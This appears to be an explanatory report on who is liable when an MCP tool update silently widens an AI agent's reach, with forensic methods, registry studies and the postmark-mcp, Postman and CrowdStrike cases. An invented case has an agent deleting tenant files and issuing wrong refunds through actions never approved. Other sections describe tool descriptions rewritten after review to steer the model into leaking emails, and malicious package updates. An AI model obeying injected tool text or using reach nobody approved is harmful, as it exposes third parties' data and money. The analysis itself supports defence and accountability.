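# Who answers for harm when a third-party tool update silently expands a deployed AI agent's reach

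## How a tool update can widen what an agent is able to do

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by calling outside programs, with a language model deciding which program to call and when. These programs, such as a mail service, a payment service or a file store, are the agent's tools. Another company usually writes the tool and can change it. An update may give the agent abilities that the business running it has not approved. If the agent uses one of them and a third party loses money or data, several companies have contributed to the loss, and it takes some work to establish which of them should pay and which should have given warning.

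An agent's *reach* is everything it can actually read, change or send with its tools and credentials (the digital keys that prove it has permission to use a service). A *silent expansion* is an increase in reach that takes effect without anyone telling or asking the business that runs the agent, whether or not the update behind it is malicious.

### The four parties

The *operator* is the company or person who deploys the agent and grants it access. The *tool provider* writes, publishes or hosts the tool and can change it. The *model developer* trained the language model the agent runs on. The *reviewer* approved the tool and may be a directory or app store, an outside certifier, or an employee of the operator.

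These names vary between sources. The EU's AI Act calls the operator the "deployer". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the same party the "user" and reserves "deployer" for an intermediary company that adapts a model for a particular purpose.

One company can fill two roles. A model developer that runs a directory of approved tools is also a reviewer, and so is an operator whose IT department approved an outside tool. An operator that writes its own tool is also the tool provider. Whoever assigns responsibility therefore has to examine what each company did in each role, since a company may have acted properly as model developer but not as reviewer.

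The division matters because each party knows things the others may not. Reed and colleagues describe a chain that runs from developer through deployer and user to the recipient, the person who experiences the result. They point out that developers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them, while businesses at the other end of the chain know their own use but may never hear of faults found earlier in it. A separate tool provider adds another link, and when it updates its tool, it may be the only one that knows what the new version can do.

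### An invented example: the letting agency

In an invented case, a letting agency runs an agent that uses one tool to read tenants' documents and a deposit account. The tool provider, acting in good faith, publishes an update that adds two actions, "delete files" and "issue refund". Both work immediately under the credential that the agency granted at setup. Nobody at the agency hears about the change. Nine days later the agent deletes the personal files of 40 tenants, which cost 60,000 euros to restore, and refunds 300,000 euros to the wrong accounts.

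No attacker was involved, and the credential was valid throughout. The agency is the operator, and whoever approved the tool for it saw a read-only version.

### How an agent gets its reach

Most of what follows concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common open standard agents use to discover and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the standard. The client is the software on the operator's side that connects the server to the language model. When the project that maintains MCP released the current version of the standard on 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

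The agent's client first connects to the server and requests a list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, the server returns a *tool definition* for each tool, consisting of a name, a plain-language description and a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The client passes these definitions to the language model, which reads them alongside the user's request and picks a tool. The client then sends the server a call with the tool's name and the chosen inputs, and the server carries it out.

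Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, separates the model, the agent software around it and the tools, each of which may have a different author. The model does not access the bank account directly. It returns text that includes proposed calls, and the agent software accepts or rejects each one and activates the tool for those it accepts. The operator's own software could therefore refuse a call, although much agent software passes on the model's choice without checking it.

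Each call to the tool carries a credential with *scopes*, which are permissions such as "read files" or "send mail". The server should refuse a call that needs a scope the credential lacks. If *T* is the set of actions the tool offers and *C* the set the credential permits, the agent's reach through that tool is the set of actions in both, *T* ∩ *C*. Permissions in *C* with no matching action in *T* go unused. When an update enlarges *T* to *T′*, every new action that *C* already covers becomes available at once.

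| | Tool offers | Credential permits | Agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | read documents, read account | read and delete documents, read account and pay from it | read documents, read account |
| After the update | the same, plus delete files and issue refund | unchanged | all four actions |

The letting agency's credential was too broad from the start. It did no harm while the tool could only read, and anyone who tested the agent then would have found nothing wrong.

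A tool can get broader credentials than it needs in several ways. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that the server name the scopes it requires when a client first connects. If the server names none, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the provider writes it, and any extra scopes on it make the credential broader. The authorization scheme is also optional. A tool that runs on the operator's machine should instead take its credentials from that machine's environment, so its permissions depend on the keys the operator has put there.

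Even a correct scope can be too coarse. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) observe in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that a rule allowing an agent to reach a payments service does not determine which payments it may make. Both write for Aurite AI, which sells controls of this kind, but the observation does not depend on its product.

### The routes of expansion

The simplest way an update can widen an agent's reach is by adding a new action, as in the letting agency. Once "issue refund" appears in the list of actions that the model receives, the model can choose it for the next task that seems to call for a refund. An ordinary program is largely unaffected by a new function in an outside service, because a programmer must first write code to call it. Oswal and Cadeddu explain that a model selects an agent's actions while the agent runs, so nobody can list them beforehand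 by reading the code.

An update can also add a new input to an existing action. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a real case in Desktop Commander, a tool that can run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the command function accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 also accepted "shell", a free-text field that selects the program that interprets the command. An operator's rule about permitted commands, written for one interpreter, no longer determined what could run. The study also found updates that gave the tool Firecrawl an input for a web address to which it could send data, and gave a GitLab tool an input for a target project.

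All of these updates were *backward compatible*, meaning that every call valid before the update stayed valid after it. Software developers rightly treat this as a virtue, since nothing breaks. Ameur and colleagues show why it is the wrong test for permission. Write [*S*] for the set of calls that the old input list accepts and [*S′*] for the set that the new one accepts. An update is backward compatible when

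[*S*] ⊆ [*S′*].

For an update to leave the agent's authority no wider, the inclusion has to run the other way, though only for the inputs that carry authority. These are the inputs whose value decides what the tool acts on, where data goes, on whose behalf the tool acts, or how it runs. A page number or a search filter is not among them. If *K* is the set of authority-bearing inputs and π<sub>K</sub> picks out the combinations of values they can take, the condition is

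π<sub>K</sub>[*S′*] ⊆ π<sub>K</sub>[*S*].

Desktop Commander's update satisfies the first condition and fails the second, because "shell" previously could not take a value and can now take any text. Conversely, an update that makes an optional input compulsory may break old calls without giving the agent any new ability. An operator who investigates only updates that cause errors will tend to miss those that widen the agent's reach.

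A rewritten description, by contrast, changes what the model does with permissions it already has. The model receives the description as text and may follow it as an instruction. Suppose an agent uses a mail tool from one company and a calendar tool from another, and an update to the calendar search description adds an instruction to include the text of the latest emails in every search request. The agent is allowed to read mail and search the calendar, so its credentials would block neither call, yet the calendar's provider would start receiving emails. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes this kind of change, in which a server passes review with harmless descriptions and then replaces them. The test that Ameur and colleagues propose does not catch it, because they compare inputs and allow descriptions to change.

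The server can also change while its name stays the same. Its provider may alter the code without changing the definition, an outside component the code relies on may change, or the address may start pointing to another machine. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found 370 servers in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue where users find and install tools, that had moved to a different host under the same name. They made up 4.2 per cent of the servers with more than one published version. Many such moves may be ordinary changes of hosting company, but MCP does not notify clients that have already installed the server, so an operator cannot tell an ordinary move from a takeover.

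Version numbers do not always show when a tool's behaviour has changed. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical test calls to tools on 16 servers over a period of weeks. The responses of seven tools changed while every server's recorded version stayed the same. A changed response does not necessarily mean that the tool gives an agent wider reach.

The last route, a wider scope, is the only one with a built-in checkpoint. If the letting agency's credential had covered only reading, the first attempt at a refund should have produced an "insufficient scope" error. Under the Model Context Protocol authorization rules, a client acting for a user should then request a new credential that combines the old scopes with the missing ones, while a client acting on its own behalf may do the same or give up. The service that issues credentials consults the user "if necessary", so the new credential may arrive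 with no human involved. If a person does see a consent screen, the expansion is not silent.

This checkpoint is also weak because the provider that widens a tool decides whether an old credential will cover the addition. The server determines which scope each call requires, so a provider that adds "delete files" can place it under a new scope, which forces a fresh request, or under an existing "manage documents" scope that its customers granted long ago.

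None of these routes requires bad intent. Security writers often call a change made after approval a "rug pull", which suggests fraud, but Ameur and colleagues also list as a threat an "honest-but-careless" server that widens an input to add a feature. Careless and malicious changes have the same effect on the agent's reach, but liability for them may differ.

### Installed tools and hosted tools

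Some tools come as a package, a bundle of code that runs on the operator's own machine. An update replaces the package's files. The operator can keep the old version, compare it with the new one and go back to it. The operator can easily lose this protection, because a start-up command that doesn't specify a version may fetch the newest release without anyone deciding to install it. Even then, the operator had the option of keeping the old version.

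A hosted tool runs on the provider's machines, and the operator connects to it over the internet. When the provider replaces the code, every customer gets the change at their next call. The operator has no copy of the old version to keep running. An MCP call gives only the tool's name and inputs, and the tool definition has no version field. The operator can save the old definition and refuse to proceed when the new one differs, but the saved definition cannot make the old tool run again. Unless the provider keeps the earlier version available, the operator can only accept the new tool, block part of it or stop using it.

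Hosted tools are common. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that 31,326 of the 49,562 entries in the official registry had an active hosted address in October 2026.

### What MCP requires when a tool list changes

Most of the MCP specification's rules on changed tools are recommendations, worded as what software "should" do rather than what it "must" do.

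A server may change its tool list over time. It may also declare that it announces such changes, in which case it should notify subscribed clients. To subscribe under the Model Context Protocol, a client must open a stream and request tool-list changes by name, and the server must not send kinds of message that the client did not request. A client that runs a tool locally must subscribe again whenever the connection drops and resumes. In the protocol's Python software kit, a provider's instruction to announce a change does nothing if no client has subscribed.

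A client that hasn't subscribed to change messages gets the updated tool list when it next fetches it. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) has each server state how long the client may treat the list as fresh, which is five minutes in its example. This period is a hint, and the server may change its tools before it ends. A server may also provide the period without sending any change messages.

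The message goes to software, not to a person, and indicates only that the list has changed. The client has to fetch the list again to find out what is new. A provider that followed every recommendation could have announced the letting agency's update with a single automatic signal that did not mention refunds. The specification provides no message for a change in the server's behaviour that leaves the list unchanged.

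Before July 2026, change messages travelled over a different channel. Of the hosted tools whose protocol version Wang and colleagues could observe in November, 72.9 per cent still responded only in an older version. An investigator therefore has to establish which version the client and server were using before asking whether either departed from the specification.

The client's maker largely decides how the client handles a changed list. The specification does not require the client to compare the lists, inform the operator or obtain new approval. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) traces the problem to the fact that the user approves a tool's name, and the server can then change everything else under that name. Ameur and colleagues report that the editor VS Code, for instance, keeps an existing approval as long as the tool's identifier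 stays the same.

Some clients do not fetch the new tool list promptly. In a forum post titled *MCP*, a user of the coding tool Cursor who wanted new tools to appear sooner complained that its command-line version ignores messages that the list has changed until the session restarts. This delay accidentally gives operators some protection against silent expansion, but only until the next restart.

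The specification's main safeguard applies when the model calls a tool. The Model Context Protocol page on tools recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that applications show which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation of operations. Clients must also distrust a server's labels for its tools, such as "read-only", unless they trust the server. But human confirmation is only a recommendation, and it removes much of the reason for running an agent unattended. At the letting agency, a prompt before each refund would have given an employee the chance to ask why an agent set up to read a deposit account was paying money out of it.

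## Establishing what changed and whether anyone could have noticed

An inquiry into a case like the letting agency's compares the agent's reach when someone approved the tool with its reach when the harm occurred. The investigator should recover the tool definitions first, because every later step depends on them, then date the change, list the credential's scopes, look for any notice, and work out when each party could first have known.

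### Recovering the approved tool list

The investigator needs the tool definitions that the operator or reviewer approved and the ones in force when the harm occurred. Comparing them shows which actions and inputs the update added.

For an installed package, an investigator can often recover the old tool list even if the operator has lost it. Ameur and colleagues sampled 657 past releases of official and widely downloaded MCP packages, installed each with the supporting software available on its release date, and requested its tool list. 604 (92 per cent) responded. An investigator can repeat this for successive releases of one package to find which release introduced a new action. Other packages may be harder to run. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) downloaded 1,461 MCP packages with their version histories and could get only 515 to run.

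Reinstalling a tool at its recorded version may not give an investigator the same software. During the eleven weeks of *ProbeID*, the researchers had to reinstall four servers at their recorded versions, and three tools then returned different error messages. The servers accepted a range of versions of a software library they relied on, and the reinstallation picked one from that range. The researchers had not saved the original installation, so they could not tell which version of the library it had used. An operator that records only a tool's version number would have the same problem.

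If the operator kept no copy of a hosted tool's definitions, the provider's code history may be the only complete record, and the provider may be reluctant to disclose it. The model developer may also hold a copy, since any model inputs it stores contain the tool definitions, but an investigator could easily overlook this. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) reported in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they kept nothing unless the law required it. Under a 30-day limit, the last request containing the letting agency's old tool list would be deleted 21 days after the harm.

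The investigator should also save the current list immediately, because the server may not stay online. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 hosted MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security audit of internet-facing MCP servers, reports that the number of servers the researchers could confirm fell by 41.6 per cent within 72 hours.

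| Party | Records it may hold | Consequence if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | approved definitions, installed package, credential grants, log of the agent's calls, messages received | no direct evidence of what it approved or when the change reached it |
| Tool provider | code history, release dates, server logs, notices sent | for a hosted tool, possibly no complete copy of the old version |
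| Model developer | the model's inputs and outputs, including tool definitions | no independent copy of what the model received |
| Reviewer | the version and text it assessed, the date, its decision | no proof of what the approval covered |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report identify each tool, its version, the actions it enables, the services it gives access to and the credentials it requires. They also want developers and deployers to record the agent's calls to the tool, the tool's responses and any instructions the agent received for using it. These details are useful for reconstructing the harm, but a report written afterwards describes the tool as it was at that point, not as it was when the operator approved it. The change logs they ask for cover the model and the agent software, not outside tools, so the operator also needs a copy of the tool definitions from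 the day of approval.

### Dating the change

The dates that matter are when the provider released the update, when the operator's software received it, and when the agent first used the new ability. In the letting agency case, the provider released the update nine days before the harm, and the operator's software could have received it at any point in between.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, warns that the "publishedAt" date in the official MCP registry changes with every new version. In one comparison, the date had changed for all 225 servers that had moved to a new version. An investigator who reads only the current entry could therefore date an old change too late, perhaps even after the harm. The registry's version history is safer, but it can miss changes to a hosted tool because the provider can change what the tool does without updating the registry entry.

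The operator's software may receive the update some time after its release, because Model Context Protocol (2026) lets clients reuse a saved tool list for a time. If the client logs its requests for the list, the log gives the date the update arrived.

An investigator needs a log of the agent's calls to establish the date of first use. *ChainWatch* (2026), a proposal for detecting attacks on MCP systems, points out that the MCP specification does not require anyone to keep one. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw, shows how to build a timeline from such logs. It matches the start and end of each tool call through a shared identifier and compares the result with the agent's session transcript. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may mean that someone altered the transcript.

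The investigator must also be able to connect a tool call to the person it harmed. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution whose tool logs were adequate for fixing faults but did not include the customer's case number, so auditors who started from an unfavourable decision could not reliably find the tool calls behind it. After the institution attached the case number to every call, its auditors could use it to reconstruct the whole sequence. The letting agency would need something similar to link its 40 tenants to particular deletions.

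*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving agents, advises investigators to collect as much of the model's input as they can, since manipulated text may exist only while the agent is working. It gives six months as the minimum period for keeping logs, whereas Anthropic kept inputs for 30 days by default.

Finally, the investigator should rule out changes on the operator's side. During *ProbeID*, a tool that lists the folders a server may access began to report a second folder, although nobody had updated the server. Someone had renamed a folder on the researchers' machine, leaving a link that the server followed to the folder's new location.

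### Listing the scopes

A credential's current scopes may differ from those the operator first granted. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal on consent between agents, reports that MCP has allowed clients to obtain scopes in stages since November 2025. *MCP-38* describes how scopes accumulate because servers request more for new features, but nobody removes the old ones when a feature is dropped. The investigator should therefore list the scopes at approval, immediately before the update and at the time of the harm.

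The investigator can use the tool lists and the scopes to identify the expansion exactly. Let *T* again be the actions that the tool offered at approval and *C* the actions that the credential permitted then, and let *T′* and *C′* be the corresponding sets at the time of the harm. The new reach is everything in *T′* ∩ *C′* that was not in *T* ∩ *C*.

If the harmful action was missing from *T*, the provider's update added it. If it was in *T* but missing from *C*, someone later widened the credential. If it was in both, the agent could have done the same thing on the day of approval, and the cause was something else, perhaps a rewritten description or a model error. At the letting agency, refunds and deletions were in *C* from the start, and the update added them to *T*. The loss therefore required both the provider's addition and the agency's overly broad credential.

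### Looking for a notice

The provider may have given notice by email, in a release note, through its customer portal or by an automatic signal to the client. The investigator should ask what the provider sent, whether it arrived, and whether a reader could have learned from it that the agent would be able to issue refunds.

An operator may have received notice of a change without seeing it. Ameur and colleagues built a test server that, during a session, removed a restriction on which files a tool could read and added an input for an outside web address. The server then sent a notice that its tool list had changed. Two of the main MCP software kits passed the notice only to programs whose authors had written code to receive it, and the kits sent a call using the wider inputs without flagging it. The researchers examined eight products in all, some only through their code or documentation.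 None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for new approval when a tool's inputs widened.

Agent "skills" are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) found no mechanism that notifies users when an installed skill's content changes. As with MCP tools, approval is tied to the skill's name, so it still applies after the content changes.

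### When each party could first have known

The tool provider could have known first, since it wrote the new actions or accepted them from its own developers. This does not hold when the change comes from a component or service that the provider only uses. *ProbeID* describes a tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Over 55 days, the tool's answers moved steadily away from the original ones, although its recorded version stayed the same. The researchers traced the shift to the documentation service behind the tool but could not identify the cause.

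The operator could have noticed the change as soon as its client received the new list, if it had saved the old list and compared the two. Otherwise, its next chance was the first call to the new action, and only if a person saw that call, which often doesn't happen. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source programs and software kits for running agents and found that 32 have no approval step in their default setup. An operator can switch approval on, so the investigator has to check the settings in use. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) notes that the protocol itself cannot enforce consent.

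A reviewer could have learned of the change the next time it examined the tool, if it ever did. Bharti operates a scanner that rates MCP servers from their registry descriptions. In July 2026, 747 of its 18,543 current ratings (4 per cent) were based on a description that was no longer in the registry. In 368 cases, the provider had changed the description after the rating. In the other 379, the scanner had used an outdated copy, so the rating never matched the published description. These figures come from one scanner, but for any reviewer, an approval made outdated by a later update is different from one that never matched the published tool.

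The model developer may have received both sets of definitions as input to its model. It would normally have had no reason to compare them and would not have known which actions the operator had approved.

### How often tools change

How much an operator should have expected a change depends partly on how common changes are. Several 2026 studies measure this, but they count different things.

Kraishan's August 2026 census of the official MCP registry covered 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan checked whether the server's description, the packages it offers or the address of any hosted version changed from one version's entry to the next. At least one of these changed for 4,547 servers (51.1 per cent). For 40.6 per cent of the 8,900, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while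 its description or destination changed.

By this definition, a provider that emailed every customer before moving its server would still have made a silent change. Most of the silent changes were slight. Of the roughly 3,600 servers with one, 3,242 had a rewritten description. This is a catalogue entry, limited by the registry to 100 characters, not the tool description given to the model. The registry does not record tool definitions. The 370 servers that moved to another host, 1.7 per cent of the registry, are of more concern.

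Kraishan also reports that, among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. The count starts when the server is first published, not when a customer approves a tool, so it does not show how soon an approved tool is likely to change.

Bharti followed the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, and recorded any change to an entry. Within 30 days, 11.9 per cent of entries had changed in some way, and 3.3 per cent had a new description. Three quarters of the servers observed often enough to judge never changed, while the 5 per cent that changed most often accounted for 61 per cent of all changes. Bharti shows that projecting from the daily rate, as if each change affected a different server, would therefore predict changes in 35.8 per cent of entries after 30 days, three times the measured figure. As Wang and colleagues point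 out, the observations ended on the day the revised standard came out, so they do not cover servers' behaviour under it.

An operator that connects an agent to a new and frequently revised server has more reason to expect another change than one that chooses a long-stable server. Bharti's study included 3,492 servers that were present at both its start and its midpoint. Of those that changed in the first half, 31.2 per cent changed again in the second, compared with 4.4 per cent of those that had been stable. New servers also changed more often than established ones.

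Liu and colleagues traced 9,273 past versions of the 515 servers they could run and compared each server's original tools with those in its latest version. Providers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 per cent, for a total of 54.6 per cent. The average numbers of tools per server and inputs per tool grew over time.

*ProbeID* covered 59 tools and found changes in seven. These were the three tools whose error messages changed, the documentation tool, and three weather tools, whose answers are expected to change. The researchers saw no sign of malice in any of them.

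| Study | What it followed | What counted as a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 8,900 registry servers with several versions, over eleven months | new description, package or address | 4,547 servers |
| Bharti | registry entries over 89 days | any change to the entry | 11.9% within 30 days |
| Liu and colleagues | original tools of 515 servers, first version to latest | modification or removal | 54.6% of tools |
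| *ProbeID* | 59 tools over eleven weeks | different response to the same call | 7 tools |
| Ameur and colleagues | successive releases of 39 packages, over 21 months | changed inputs, or a new tool | 1,197 changes, 907 new tools |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from their denominators. Kraishan's 51 per cent excludes 12,743 servers that had only one version and so could not show a change. The 4,547 changed servers are 21 per cent of the whole registry. Over Bharti's full 89 days, 4,652 of 18,748 servers changed, or 25 per cent. This share is higher despite the shorter period, probably because Bharti counted a change to any field. Liu and colleagues report a larger share because they counted individual tools over each server's entire recorded life.

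### How little the figures reveal about reach

These studies can miss updates like the letting agency's. MCP studies count each listed action as a tool, so by their count the agency's provider added two tools. Kraishan and Bharti would have recorded a change only if the provider had also edited its registry entry. The 54.6 per cent in *MCPEvol-Bench* excludes added tools because it covers only those in the first version. *ProbeID* repeated old calls to existing tools, so it would not have tried the new ones.

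The registry contains an indirect sign that servers are gaining tools. Bharti found 861 servers whose descriptions include a tool count. Providers raised that count 248 times, once from 8 to 27 in a single day, and lowered it 17 times. Nobody checked the providers' counts against the actual tool lists.

Ameur and colleagues come closest to counting expansions. Between successive releases of the 39 packages, providers added 907 tools and changed the inputs of existing tools 1,197 times. Of those changes, 580 kept every old call valid, and 412 of the 580 widened some input. The researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened an input that carries authority, such as one that determines where data goes. All the changes that their automatic labelling flagged as carrying authority were in third-party packages, most of them in just two. They describe the work as a pilot showing that such changes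 occur, not as an estimate of how common they are.

These counts cover only what the tools offered. None of the five studies examined customers' credentials, so they cannot show how often an agent could use a new action immediately. None counted cases of harm either. This research does not support the claim that "half of all tools silently expand."

### Changed tools and the model's mistakes

An update may also lead an agent to misuse abilities it already had. Liu and colleagues gave 12 language models 201 tasks, first with the original tools and then with versions that another model had modified in several rounds. On a ten-point scale for task completion, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77, and the scores of a few weaker models did not fall. Of the eleven kinds of modification, adding a tool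 lowered scores the most.

The modified tools were simulations, so the researchers also tested 50 real past versions. The three strongest models scored between 4.1 and 12.3 per cent lower on the old versions than on the current ones. This suggests that results depend on a tool's version, but it does not show that real updates make agents worse. The study also left out servers that require an access key, which includes many commercial services, and newer models may cope better. Where possible, an investigator can rerun the agent's task with both versions of the tool. If the agent makes the same mistake with the old version, the update probably did not cause it.

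### Honest and hostile changes

Kraishan found that silent changes and security weaknesses tend to occur in the same servers. A pattern-matching scanner searched the published code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions, the odds of the scanner flagging a serious weakness were 2.96 times as high for servers with a silent change as for those without. The odds are the number of servers flagged divided by the number not flagged. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 2.56 to 3.42, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

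This correlation does not show that silent changes create weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that both come from careless development. Code size may also contribute, since larger code bases produced more findings and the comparison did not adjust for size. Of the 294 scanner findings that Kraishan checked by hand, 129 were false alarms. A silent change is a reason to inspect a server more closely, but it cannot prove that a particular provider was negligent.

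The same scanner searched tool descriptions for hidden instructions to the model and found none in the 14,353 servers. This is limited evidence because the scanner recognises only known patterns and could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories it searched. *Exposed by Design*, which tested running servers in July 2026, flagged 47 of 414 for tampered tool descriptions. Its sample came from internet scans and several catalogues, not only from the official registry, and a flag from an automated audit does not prove an attack.

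Most of the changes recorded in the registry studies look like ordinary maintenance, and none of the studies found deliberate attacks in large numbers. Such attacks do happen, as when an update to the mail tool postmark-mcp secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. An investigator should therefore start by assuming the update was honest and look for specific evidence of intent, such as a concealed instruction or data sent somewhere the tool has no reason to send it.

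## Comparing the case with earlier harmful software updates

The letting agency's case is invented, but real companies and their customers have suffered losses through software that somebody else controlled. Updates in 2025 made two tools for AI agents, postmark-mcp and Postman's MCP server, malicious. CrowdStrike's faulty update of 2024 and the MOVEit data theft of 2023 did not involve agents, but both led to lawsuits against a software provider. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI added abilities to four ChatGPT apps and told its customers. The useful questions for each case are who made the change, who heard about it and when, who discovered the harm, who bore the loss, and who had to answer for it.

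### postmark-mcp: a mail tool that copied its users' emails

The tool postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service, but Postmark did not make it. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that a developer copied the code of Postmark's MCP server and published it under the same name on npm, a public catalogue of software packages. Koi counted fifteen early versions that worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer.

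Koi found no other change in that version. An agent would have called the same action for sending mail, with the same credential, and received the usual confirmation. In the notation used earlier, *T* ∩ *C* did not grow, so an investigator who compared only tool lists and scopes would have cleared the update. The evidence was in the package's code and in the mail logs, where the extra recipient appeared. An investigator therefore also has to check whether actions available both before and after an update still do the same thing.

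Accounts of the timing differ. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the hostile version to 17 September. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* gives the same date for the hostile version. OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, listed it on 26 September as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). On these dates, users had two days to start trusting the tool, and the hostile version circulated for nine days before OSV listed it. But Koi described a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it turns hostile, and Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reported that the tool had been forwarding emails for months.

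The download figures fit the shorter timeline better. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads, while Koi reported 1,500 a week. At that weekly rate, the total would be far higher after several months, but a package less than two weeks old could match both figures. At some companies the copying may have continued long after the discovery, because deleting a package from npm does not remove it from machines that already have it.

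Koi's count of victims is, by its own account, a guess. Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. However, one organisation may download a package many times, and some of the downloads were presumably of clean versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeated the figure of 300 organisations but described it as about 20 per cent of 15,000 users, which would be 3,000.

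Koi sells a product that screens such packages, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. But its technical finding has other support. OSV's entry draws on Google's open-source security team, and Postmark also warned its customers about the hidden copies. It remains unknown how many emails the developer received and whether he used them.

The companies that installed the tool bore the loss, as did anyone whose details were in their outgoing mail. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) advised everyone who had installed it since mid-September to assume they had been exposed, remove the package, replace any credentials they had sent through it and search their mail logs. Operators had to do this work even if they lost nothing of value.

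It is unclear whether anyone has had to answer for the attack. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the developer did not reply to Koi and deleted the package. Koi describes him as a software engineer in Paris who used his real name, so a claimant would at least have a person to pursue. Neither Koi's report nor Postmark's statement mentions a lawsuit or a criminal charge, but both appeared soon after the discovery, so proceedings may have started later.

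Postmark denied involvement and said it had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. An operator that believed it was dealing with Postmark was relying on a stranger. The operator could have discovered this by looking for the package in Postmark's documentation, and a court might ask why it had not. An investigator should therefore confirm who the tool provider is before asking what that provider did wrong.

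### Postman's MCP server: hostile versions of an official package

In a second case from late 2025, checking the publisher would not have been enough. Postman, which has no connection with Postmark, makes software for building and testing links between programs. It publishes an MCP server on npm under its own name. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of that server as malicious and credits the discovery to Amazon Inspector, a security scanning service.

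The entry cites reports on "Shai-Hulud 2.0", an attack that compromised npm packages from Zapier, ENS Domains and other well-known publishers. This suggests that an outsider, not Postman, inserted the hostile code. Postman would then be both the tool provider and a victim. A claimant could not accuse it of intending the harm, but could ask whether it had protected its publishing account properly and how quickly it warned users.

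OSV's technical entry does not give the number of installations, the data taken or any legal consequences, so the case does not help establish who is liable. The case shows that an operator can choose a reputable provider, install the genuine package and still receive a hostile update. An operator that had fixed its installation to an earlier version (*pinning*) would not have received the listed versions automatically.

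### CrowdStrike: a dispute over permission to update

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and receives updates from the company. In July 2024, a defective update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). There was no attacker, and customers discovered the problem when their machines stopped working.

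Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike on 25 October 2024. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Delta claimed more than $500 million in direct losses. The airline estimated that it cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, affecting about 1.3 million people.

Delta and CrowdStrike disagree partly over whether CrowdStrike had permission to install the update. Delta's complaint, quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, alleged that CrowdStrike installed it "without its knowledge or consent". Delta also alleged that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and did not use staged deployment, which means releasing software to a few customers first. CrowdStrike replied that its subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, according to the aviation news service ch-aviation.

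Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia ruled on 16 May 2025 that much of Delta's suit against CrowdStrike could continue. Delta may try to prove gross negligence (a serious failure of care) and computer trespass (using a computer without authority). The Star reports that a narrowed fraud claim also survived, in which Delta argues that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers.

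News reports differ on how much of the case remains. Jones, writing for The Register, reports that the judge removed the claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission, which could leave a narrower fraud claim in place. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices among the rejected allegations. This conflicts with The Star's account of the fraud claim. Both report that gross negligence and computer trespass remain.

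Ellerbe was deciding whether Delta's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and she did not find that CrowdStrike did anything wrong. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her as applying the "indulgent standards" that govern this stage. Transportation Today adds that a Georgia court may dismiss a complaint only if it is certain that no claim could succeed.

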